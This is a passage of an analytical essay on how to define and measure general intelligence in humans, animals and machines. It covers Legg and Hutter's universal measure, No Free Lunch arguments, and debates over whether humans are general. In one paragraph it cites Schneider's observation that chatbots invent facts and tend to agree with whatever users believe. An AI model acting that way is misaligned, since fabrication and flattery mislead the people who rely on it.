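Yampolskiy also separates AGI from human-level AI, but his conclusion conflicts with the argument from evolution. His AGI can learn everything humans can and more. He ranks human-level AI as at most equal to AGI, and AGI as equal to superintelligence, so on his terms a general machine that was weaker than us, or that could never learn some human skill, would be a contradiction. His proof is less useful than his remark that dolphins, elephants, mice and humans are all general within limits, over sets of domains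 that overlap but aren't identical. For example, humans can't learn animals' "languages", and animals can't learn chess. Without his strict definition, a general machine could cover another set of domains that overlaps with ours.

### Extras that may be essential

The argument from evolution is weakest where it treats an ability as an extra. For example, the skills that let us outwit other people also let us learn from them, so they matter even for algebra, which seems to have nothing to do with outwitting anyone. Humans had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone did algebra, and a child who grew up alone today wouldn't invent it. Children learn it by following explanations of what other people worked out. If most of our range of abilities comes from learning from others, a machine without social abilities would also lack generality.

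*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of this idea. Its cultural intelligence hypothesis attributes the difference between humans and other apes mainly to social skills that appear early in life and let children take part in a culture and exchange knowledge. This hypothesis predicts that very young children will outperform other apes mainly on social problems, whereas the rival hypothesis, that humans simply have more general intelligence, predicts an advantage on every kind of problem.

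*Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) reports on tests of 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were two and a half, too young for reading or school to have affected the results. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes the test battery as 16 tasks divided between a physical scale and a social one. In one task, an experimenter showed how to get a treat out of a tube. The children followed the example, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

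Children and chimpanzees had very similar skills with the physical world, but the children outperformed both ape species on most of the social tasks. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in MindBlog's *Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (2007), this contradicts the hypothesis that humans simply have more general intelligence.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with much more mature animals. A toddler who equals a ten-year-old chimpanzee at physical problems may well have a stronger general capacity that hasn't finished developing. Testing ten-year-old children wouldn't settle the question, because they have had years of teaching, and nobody could tell whether the teaching or the capacity had put them ahead.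 Herrmann and colleagues had good reason to test children so young, but their results neither establish nor rule out a stronger general capacity.

The physical tasks may also be too crude to detect this difference. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Ravens have too. If monkeys, apes and a bird all get similar scores, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent. The social gap is also less clear than it once looked. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later experiments in which chimpanzees looked in advance towards the place where someone wrongly believed an object to be, which suggests they have some grasp of false beliefs.

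A study of orangutans gives the objection better support. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with their more solitary Bornean relatives. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, more cautious, and better at holding back an impulse. The researchers take this as a sign that when evolution favours learning from others, it also improves the ability to learn alone. The result is suggestive at best, because two species can differ for many reasons. But if the researchers are right, social and general abilities evolved together in apes, and neither should be treated as an optional addition.

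These experiments concern only how primates became good learners, and a machine might become one in another way. A toddler's social skills give her access to what other people already know. A machine can get much of that knowledge by reading. It can also get knowledge through copying. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can duplicate an AI system's memory along with its code, so a new copy starts with everything the old one had learned, without either having to understand the other's intentions.

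The objection therefore shows that a general machine probably needs some way to learn what others have found out, but not that it needs human social skills. Much of what a good nurse or carpenter knows isn't written down, and watching and asking may be the only ways to learn it. A machine that could do neither would have to rediscover a great deal, so it could do fewer things.

### A measure without humans

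If it is so hard to tell which human abilities are essential, a definition of intelligence that lists none of them would help. Legg and Hutter (2007) set out to write one in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted it to apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so it could not depend on any particular senses, environments or goals.

Existing tests couldn't measure intelligence across people, animals and machines. An IQ score ranks a person within a group, which is of little use when one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the group changes with every advance in technology. Tests designed by people also tend to favour human senses. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other means, so an experimenter who used only lights and sounds would underrate them. Some abilities once taken as signs of a good mind in intelligence tests, such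 as memory for digits and mental arithmetic, are trivial for a computer.

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this definition exact, they borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Rewards replace instructions because nobody can explain a task to a rat or to a machine that doesn't understand language. The drawback is that an agent may score low either because it couldn't solve the problem or because it never worked out what the problem was.

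The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, including its rewards. It can be anything that a computer program could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a world with other agents in it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
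- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments have to be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would never add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for the simplest explanation, known as Occam's razor, as a mark of intelligence. Human intelligence tests rely on this preference too. In Raven's matrices, the correct answer continues the simplest pattern that fits the pictures.

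Here is an example with only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are one, two and three bits long.

| Environment | Weight | Agent P's reward | Agent Q's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

P's total is 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.5, and Q's is 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5. They are equally intelligent by this measure, although P does very well in the second environment and Q does very poorly there. If one of them had a human's strengths and weaknesses, the other would match its score with a different set.

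The measure can overrate a specialist, as the simple average did in the earlier example. An agent that scored 1 in the first environment and 0 in the other two would also total 0.5. With infinitely many environments, no single success determines the whole score, but success in the simplest environments still counts for a great deal. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

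Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It then takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward in the long run. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, explain that AIXI earns the highest weighted average reward across environments, but not the highest reward in each one. A more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests. So an agent can have the highest possible universal intelligence and still have an uneven profile.

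Yampolskiy draws a bolder conclusion from the measure. He suggests that an agent combining the separate abilities of AI in 2020 would already have been more intelligent than any individual human, on average across all possible problems. But he leaves out the weights that Legg and Hutter's average depends on, and no such agent existed.

### Can anyone calculate it?

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method can find K. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter one. But no procedure can always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce an answer or run for ever.

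Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test and offer an approximation instead. An evaluator can sample environments by generating programs from random bits, which makes short programs more likely than long ones. The evaluator then runs each program for a limited time and averages the agent's rewards. This average is an estimate of the agent's intelligence, just as an exam mark is an estimate of a student's knowledge.

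A definition can also be useful without being a test. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. They say they don't mean Legg and Hutter's measure literally, but they use it to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum extending far beyond humans. Their working definition of AGI is a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Legg and Hutter both signed the paper, even though their own measure doesn't refer to humans. The two positions are consistent, but they show how hard it is to describe real systems without comparing them to humans.

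### The choice of reference machine

The other objection is more fundamental, because it would hold even if we could calculate K. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in theoretical terms, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A pattern that takes three bits to describe on one such machine may take thirty on another.

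In the three-environment example, different reference machines could assign the weights differently.

| Weights of the first, second and third environments | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The agents haven't changed, but they are tied in the first row, P leads in the second and Q leads in the third.

The choice of machine matters more for weighting environments than for predicting a sequence. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter program, so changing the machine can change K by at most the length of the interpreter. This is the usual argument that the choice hardly matters, and it works for prediction, where a predictor that starts with odd assumptions makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so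 an interpreter of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an agent that acts on bad assumptions may never collect the data that would correct them. For example, if it is convinced that a door leads to disaster, it won't open the door and so won't find out that it was wrong.

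Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button. They define a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. They show that AIXI's initial weights over environments can legitimately be chosen to put almost all the weight on the trap. Suppose AIXI starts with 99% of its belief in the trap and 1% in the normal mixture of environments. The two look identical while it presses the button, so its experience doesn't change these odds. If it stops pressing, it expects at most 1% of the maximum reward, because it is 99% sure of getting nothing. It therefore keeps pressing unless it expects even less reward from doing so.

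The choice of reference machine can therefore bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the highest available score, or bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their conclusion carries some weight because Hutter is one of the two people the measure is named after.

Defenders can answer that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call one of their other constructions unnatural. It makes every action equally good throughout an agent's finite life, but only by using a machine that has no short programs. If we could say what makes a reference machine natural, we might exclude the troublesome ones. Researchers have tried, but Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of an answer.

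A more modest repair fixes one point on the scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes choosing symmetric weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. We could do this by giving every environment an equally weighted twin that looks the same but replaces each reward r with 1 − r, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3. An agent that ignored its rewards would then gain in one twin whatever it lost in the other, and only an agent that learned from them could score above 1/2. This doesn't settle how to rank two agents that both learn.

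Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring the simplest explanation of what we have seen does not justify counting success in simple worlds for more. This measure gives an agent little credit for excelling in complicated environments, such as a hospital or a parliament, whatever reference machine we choose.

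To bring the measure closer to what people care about, Genewein and colleagues mention restricting it to tasks of current or future human interest, or at least giving those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would remove many of AIXI's guarantees. It would also bring humans back into the definition, much as Chollet's choice of scope does, but only as the people who choose the tasks. P and Q could still get equal scores on a list of tasks chosen by humans, with strengths as different as before.

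## The case against a single scale of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure can rank any two agents, but only after someone has chosen a reference machine, and different choices give different rankings. Some critics conclude that there is no true scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence has too many dimensions for one number to capture. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that humans are specialists and that researchers should stop aiming at generality. A reader could accept the criticism of measurement and still reject the claim that humans are specialists.

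### Too many dimensions for one number

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places every intelligent being somewhere on a line. Chess programs are low on the line, humans and human-level machines are further up, and superintelligence, which exceeds people in practically everything, is at the far end. The line may be rough, and progress along it may be fast or slow. But anyone who predicts that machine intelligence will grow exponentially needs such a line, because growth has to be measured on some scale.

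To measure general intelligence on a single scale, somebody has to list the kinds of task that count, weight each one, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that we could do this, and could even add a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. But they object that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

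This disagreement is easy to produce. The invented System A scored 250 in mathematics, 100 in writing, 40 in spatial reasoning and 10 in social judgement. System B scored 60 in all four areas, and the human reference scored 100 in all four.

| Weights for mathematics, writing, spatial reasoning, social judgement | Human reference | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 100 | 100 | 60 |
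| 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 100 | 112 | 60 |
| 20%, 25%, 25%, 30% | 100 | 88 | 60 |

A scores higher than the human if we move five percentage points of weight from social judgement to mathematics, and lower if we move five points the other way. We can't determine which weights are right from facts about A or about people.

But the human scores higher than B in every row, and would under any weights, because the human is ahead in every domain. So the argument rules out a complete ranking but not a partial one. We rank people's health in much the same way. Nobody can say whether a runner with diabetes is healthier than an office worker with a bad back, but both are healthier than a patient in intensive care.

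Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept this. They grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. A metric that counted little except chess would be an exception. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. So they reject the single scale but keep the idea that one system can be more general than another.

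Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one underlying ability produces success in all the domains. If one did, science might be able to discover the right weights. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that people have a set of more specific aptitudes instead of an all-purpose mechanism. Their own example is vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it isn't clear why this skill and verbal puzzle-solving should count as parts of one ability. Yet excluding vision would leave out a huge part of what most human minds do.

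This part of their case depends on evidence, unlike the point about weights. They say themselves that a single number loses more information the more weakly abilities correlate. If machines' abilities rose together closely enough, most plausible weights would rank machines in the same order, and the arbitrary choice of weights would hardly matter. Philosophers need statistics to settle whether machines' abilities do rise together this closely.

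### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how closely a mind resembles ours instead of where it falls on a single scale. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it differs. An outwardly familiar intelligence behaves as we do on tasks that require intelligence, and an inwardly familiar one also uses the same mechanisms. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, though even an octopus, like us, has a body, finds food and mates. AI shares no evolutionary history with us, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it the strangest intelligence we have met.

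Calling an intelligence "strange" makes clear that it is being compared with a particular group's, whereas "human-level" sounds like a neutral measurement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel want people to say which group they mean. A hunter-gatherer's intelligence may be less familiar to an American professor than a neighbour's, but that doesn't make it worse. For the same reason, they think one bizarre error shows little about a machine's general intelligence, just as our susceptibility to optical illusions shows little about ours.

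It is also harder to decide how to treat a machine morally if its intelligence is unlike ours. Some people treat intelligence as a sign that a being has feelings or belongs to the moral community. Intelligence and feelings may occur together in the animals we know, but a machine might have one without the other.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two have different architectures. That doesn't follow from their claims about dimensions, because a machine could be a thousand times better than us at mathematics and only slightly better at reading faces. Such a machine would have a very strange profile of abilities but no weakness by human standards.

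They take part of their view from another philosopher, Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems". A savant system has some extreme abilities and some serious deficits compared with people. A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds, but it also invents facts and tends to agree with whatever its user already believes. Schneider still regards chatbots as general intelligences, because they combine material from different subjects and from text, images and speech. She reserves "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks matches that of a normal human. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel are uneasy about the word "savant", because people have long used it to stereotype autistic people.)

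Schneider argues that developers could reach superintelligence without first building strict AGI. Suppose they repair a chatbot's weaknesses one after another. The chatbot is already far better than any person at some things, and they have no reason to weaken those abilities just to satisfy a definition. Once they have pushed its remaining abilities past ours, it will outperform people at everything without ever having resembled a person. In the usual story, a human-like AGI comes first and then improves itself rapidly. Anyone who waits for the human-like stage may overlook a more powerful system that skips it.

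Her examples come mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of the deficits she lists may shrink or disappear. The argument would still hold if just one ability became superhuman before the last weakness was gone, because the system would then never have a human profile of abilities.

A defender of the linear model could accept all this and still argue that a savant system on its way to superintelligence must at some point equal a human overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this model to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, though not by the same path. They answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Suppose System A's spatial reasoning and social judgement improve until both score above 100. A was already human-level by its average score before the improvement began, but by its lowest score it becomes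 human-level only when its last weakness disappears. Those two dates could be years apart, and nothing about A determines which one is correct.

One threshold for AGI avoids this objection. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defining AGI as performing *all* tasks at the level of a human expert is coherent however uneven a system's profile is. This definition needs no weights, because strength in one task can't make up for weakness in another. But an uneven profile makes it hard to tell how far a system is from the threshold. A system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be close to AGI for most purposes if the other 20 percent are wine tasting and a few dying crafts, but it may have a long way to go if they include learning from experience.

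The threshold still requires someone to write a list of tasks. It is also far above any individual's abilities, since nobody is an expert at everything. A machine that passed would clearly be as capable as people on the listed tasks, but a pocket calculator and the most capable scientist in history could both fail.

### Are humans general?

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued against human generality more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025 than in his paper. He called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us.

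People usually call humans general for one of two reasons. An educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly, and humans can also train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular. The range looks wide only because we measure it by the things humans do and don't notice what lies outside it. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, which is why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although walking has been harder than chess for computers.

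Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since computers play far better and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. LeCun's explanation is that strong chess requires searching a branching tree of possible moves, and human brains have too little speed and memory for it.

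The example shows that humans play chess poorly by machine standards, but it is weak evidence of how many things humans can learn. Carlsen had to learn chess, and he could have learned bridge or Portuguese instead, as Deep Blue could not. His losses to computers show a lower level of skill in one domain without narrowing the range of things he can learn.

It also matters that people wrote the programs that beat him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied to LeCun that it was remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive for miles underwater, but neither can do what the other does.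 Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either, in machines they designed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the sea to support the opposite conclusion, listing the deep ocean, interstellar space and the Earth's crust among the places where almost all human plans would quickly fail. But someone who falls overboard drowns because she can't breathe water, however well she thinks. If intelligence is the use of information to achieve goals, engineers who design a submarine are using theirs to achieve goals in the deep ocean. An unaided human does have a much narrower range than a human with tools and time. But a fair comparison with machines that took away the human's submarine would also have to take away the machine's calculator and search engine.

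Hassabis also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns, but claimed that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that this is because brains are approximate Turing machines, able in principle to run any program. The entrepreneur Elon Musk endorsed the argument in a post.

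Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they have not confused universal intelligence with general intelligence, because humans have neither. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. The researchers doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. But even if brains are, a real person has finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

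They are right that Hassabis's argument proves too little, because a machine can be able to run any program without being generally intelligent. With enough extra memory and centuries of running time, the computer inside Deep Blue could have run a modern language model, but someone would have had to supply the program. A general learner has to work out for itself what to do. Hassabis would have made a stronger argument by citing what humans have actually learned in their limited lifetimes.

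But Goldfeder and colleagues ask for too much when they compare human abilities with all possible problems. Arbital's entry on AGI describes a similar mistake, which is to infer that there is nothing remarkable about how many more domains humans can learn than chimpanzees, because no intelligence is perfectly general. The premise is true, according to the entry. A secure hash function scrambles a long random string in a way that nobody can reverse, so a tiny program with the string stored in its memory can identify the original while a far larger superintelligence can't. Minds therefore differ only in how many problems they can solve. But the inference commits the continuum fallacy, which denies a real difference because there is no sharp boundary, as if nobody were tall because no exact height separates tall people from everyone else.

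The charge applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that human intelligence isn't general "in any meaningful way", but not to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who treat generality as a matter of degree. The charge also doesn't prove that a single ability separates us from chimpanzees, since we might owe our wider range to one new capacity or to many. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are sure the concept of general intelligence is meaningful, acknowledge in *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of it.

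### Three tests and the No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for a definition of AGI. It must be feasible, meaning that someone could in principle build what it describes. It must be consistent, meaning that if it claims generality, what it describes is really general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. In their view, every commonly used definition fails at least one of these tests.

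They find Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it calls an intelligence general while limiting it to what well-educated adults can do. They fault Chollet's for the same reason, although he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They call OpenAI's definition impossible to assess because evaluators would have to test a system on an ever-growing list of jobs. They say Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible because no finite system could be highly capable in every computable environment.

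The charge of inconsistency works only if "general" means "unlimited", which it rarely does. A general practitioner is still called general even though she doesn't perform heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is a quarrel about words, and they answer that words matter when they name the goal of a field. Researchers who believe that humans are the model of generality may settle for imitating them. That risk is a good reason to be careful about the goal, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory.

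The charge of infeasibility relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single learning algorithm or search strategy works best for every problem. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 work. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives an exact version for supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from labelled examples.

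Suppose there is a finite set of inputs, and each input has one of |Y| possible labels. The algorithm sees the correct labels of some inputs and has to predict the others. Suppose also that every possible way of labelling the whole set is equally probable. Then, for any algorithm and any choice of training inputs, the expected proportion of wrong predictions on the unseen inputs is

(|Y| − 1) ÷ |Y|

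With two labels, this is 1/2, and with four, it is 3/4. Random guessing does exactly as well.

For example, suppose each of four closed boxes contains a black or a white ball, so there are sixteen possible arrangements. We open the first three and find black, white, black. One learner notices that the colours alternate and predicts white for the fourth box, while another predicts black for no reason. Only two of the sixteen arrangements fit these observations, one with white in the fourth box and one with black. If they are equally probable, each learner has a 50% chance of being right. Noticing the pattern doesn't help, because treating the two arrangements as equally probable assumes that the first three balls carry no information about the fourth.

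The theorem therefore describes a world in which nobody can learn anything from experience. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* observes that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should focus on particular domains. Goldfeder and colleagues make this argument, but the theorem doesn't favour specialists. Averaged over all possible labellings, an algorithm designed for proteins also does no better than random guessing. It does well on proteins because its assumptions suit them. A more general algorithm can do well on many kinds of problem if they have enough in common for one set of assumptions to suit them all.

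Most possible problems have nothing in common with each other or with anything else. If each of a million inputs gets one of two labels, any labelling can be written as a string of a million bits, and there are 2^1,000,000 such strings. Fewer than 2^999,990 programs are more than ten bits shorter than that, and each program can produce at most one string. So fewer than one labelling in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits out of a million. Nearly all the others are noise, so an average over all labellings is almost entirely an average over noise. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, but most of the functions we miss are noise of this kind, and there seems little reason to count them as blind spots.

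*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people and machines actually face share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have built-in preferences that suit that structure. It also argues that a preference for simple labellings is enough for learning when the data follow a simple pattern. If so, one learner can succeed in many domains without being designed for any of them.

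The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Their ideal agent, AIXI, needs unlimited computing power, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nobody could build it, but that limit has nothing to do with the theorem. They are also right that every learner relies on assumptions about its problems. They and Hassabis disagree about how many useful problems one set of assumptions will serve, and the theorem can't settle that question.

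Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. This is true if the tasks share nothing. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort and ten tasks. If it has to learn each task separately, it can spend 10 units on each. But if it spends 80 units on something that helps with all ten, such as learning to read, and divides the other 20 equally, each task benefits from 82 units. A specialist that spends all 100 units on one task is still slightly ahead on that task, but it can't do the other nine.

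The evidence for specialists is better than the theory. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became far more accurate than earlier programs after its designers built and trained it for that one purpose. Training a model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them when they compete for the same capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein shapes and fold laundry. They make an exception for a system that specialises internally, by sending different questions to different parts of itself. This exception is large, because people could use such a system for both tasks, and it would be as general as they needed.

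The history of game-playing programs also gives some support to generalists. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Deep Blue's methods couldn't handle Go, whereas a variant of the algorithm that first mastered Go later broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. So the more general method did better even at chess, the game Deep Blue was built to play. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that the newer methods still succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks. That is true, but it would be true of any general learner. How far this approach can go depends on how large the families are.

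### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. Evaluators would measure how quickly it learned new skills, rather than use a fixed checklist or treat human scores as the goal. The idea is close to Chollet's, except that he wants to compare machines with people. Goldfeder and colleagues think adaptability will probably require systems that learn from unlabelled data and plan using internal models of the world, but they include neither in the definition.

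SAI looks more feasible than a machine that can already do everything, because it only has to be able to learn each task when somebody needs it. Similarly, a bright school-leaver could become a surgeon or a barrister, but wouldn't have time to become both. Still, a machine that could learn to beat people at *any* human task would have general intelligence by the definition at the start of this subject, and would be more capable than most definitions of AGI require. So although Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", they ask for more generality than most people who use it.

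SAI also does less well on their third test than they suggest. Suppose one system needs a day to learn protein folding and 19 days to learn laundry folding, while another needs ten days for each, so their average times are equal. The first system ranks ahead, at 8.2 days, if protein folding gets 60% of the weight, but behind, at 11.8 days, if laundry folding does. The weights have to reflect how useful each task is, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say that its exact definition is largely a separate question. Measuring speed instead of skill therefore doesn't remove the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel found in any single scale of general intelligence.

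Speed of learning is still a better measure of generality than a stock of skills. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the concept that LeCun rejects, but their advice for assessing it is much the same as his. They recommend asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows.

### An archipelago of experts

*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the difference with two women who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and to her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even help plan another town. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that general intelligence involves more of what Beth does.

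The philosopher Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, thinks that human experts are mostly like Alice. He is answering Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argued that real intelligence does "more with less" by applying a few compact ideas to many problems, as physicists apply the inverse-square law to both gravity and electric charge. Kilov replies that people seldom manage this. In a 1980 experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The same solution works, with weak rays converging from several directions, but only three of 15 participants found it without being told that the story was relevant.

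Experts don't seem to transfer their skills easily either. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists do poorly with heart patients. In one study, bridge players had to adapt to arbitrary rule changes, and the most expert players had the most trouble. Kilov concludes that human expertise is a collection of separate skills. If we call that intelligence in people, he argues, we should also recognise a machine made of millions of specialised modules as a general intelligence, even if no common principle connects them.

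He therefore draws the opposite conclusion to Goldfeder and colleagues from similar premises. They think humans are too specialised to count as general, while he thinks a large enough collection of specialties is all that being general requires.

Kilov's evidence gives good reason to doubt that experts' skills transfer to new fields. He accepts that they sometimes do, and he counts the inverse-square law as a genuine case. The tumour experiments also show that people often fail to notice an analogy they are able to use. In another version, the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, and all of them solved the problem.

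But these studies mostly test the skills experts already have, and provide much less evidence about how people acquire new ones. The radiologist who can't find Waldo could have trained as a neurologist, and she may learn bridge when she retires. She has a general ability to learn new specialties, which a collection of finished modules need not have. Without that ability, a machine with a million specialties would be helpless when given a job that none of them covered.

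## Whether abilities rise together in machines

A machine with many separate specialties and a machine with one general ability might have the same skills today, but they should improve differently. If one ability serves many tasks, a machine that gets better at some of them should get better at the rest. If each task needs its own mechanism, progress on one is a poor guide to progress on another, and developers have to improve each skill separately.

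### Blue cars and red cars

Arbital's entry on AGI illustrates the dispute with an imagined dialogue. One speaker proposes to make AI safe by building an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. The other replies that this is like wanting an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The two tasks require nearly the same mental work, so a machine that can do one would need very little more to do the other. Its designers would have to add something specifically to keep it from driving red cars, and if that part failed, the machine would drive them.

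The proposer objects that red cars and blue cars aren't identical, and that a specialist in blue cars would probably be more efficient. But nobody can list in advance every road a blue car will have to travel. A machine that can reliably drive any blue car must cope with a range of unforeseen problems, and red cars present the same range. The argument depends mostly on this step. If the machine only had to drive one blue car round one track, it could replay a fixed sequence of turns, which would be useless anywhere else.

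The entry also gives an absurd case on the other side, in which someone insists that a machine can't play noughts and crosses without an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. People have made the same mistake in serious predictions about harder games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached a superhuman level at Go without general intelligence. It could plan only legal moves, so it could never have worked out that phoning its opponent in the middle of the night might tire them and help it win.

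Most real disputes lie between these two cases. A machine might be superb at engineering but have little grasp of human psychology, or the two abilities might share so much that a machine with one could soon acquire the other. The answer depends on how much more engineers would have to do to give a machine the second ability if they had built it for the first in the most straightforward way.

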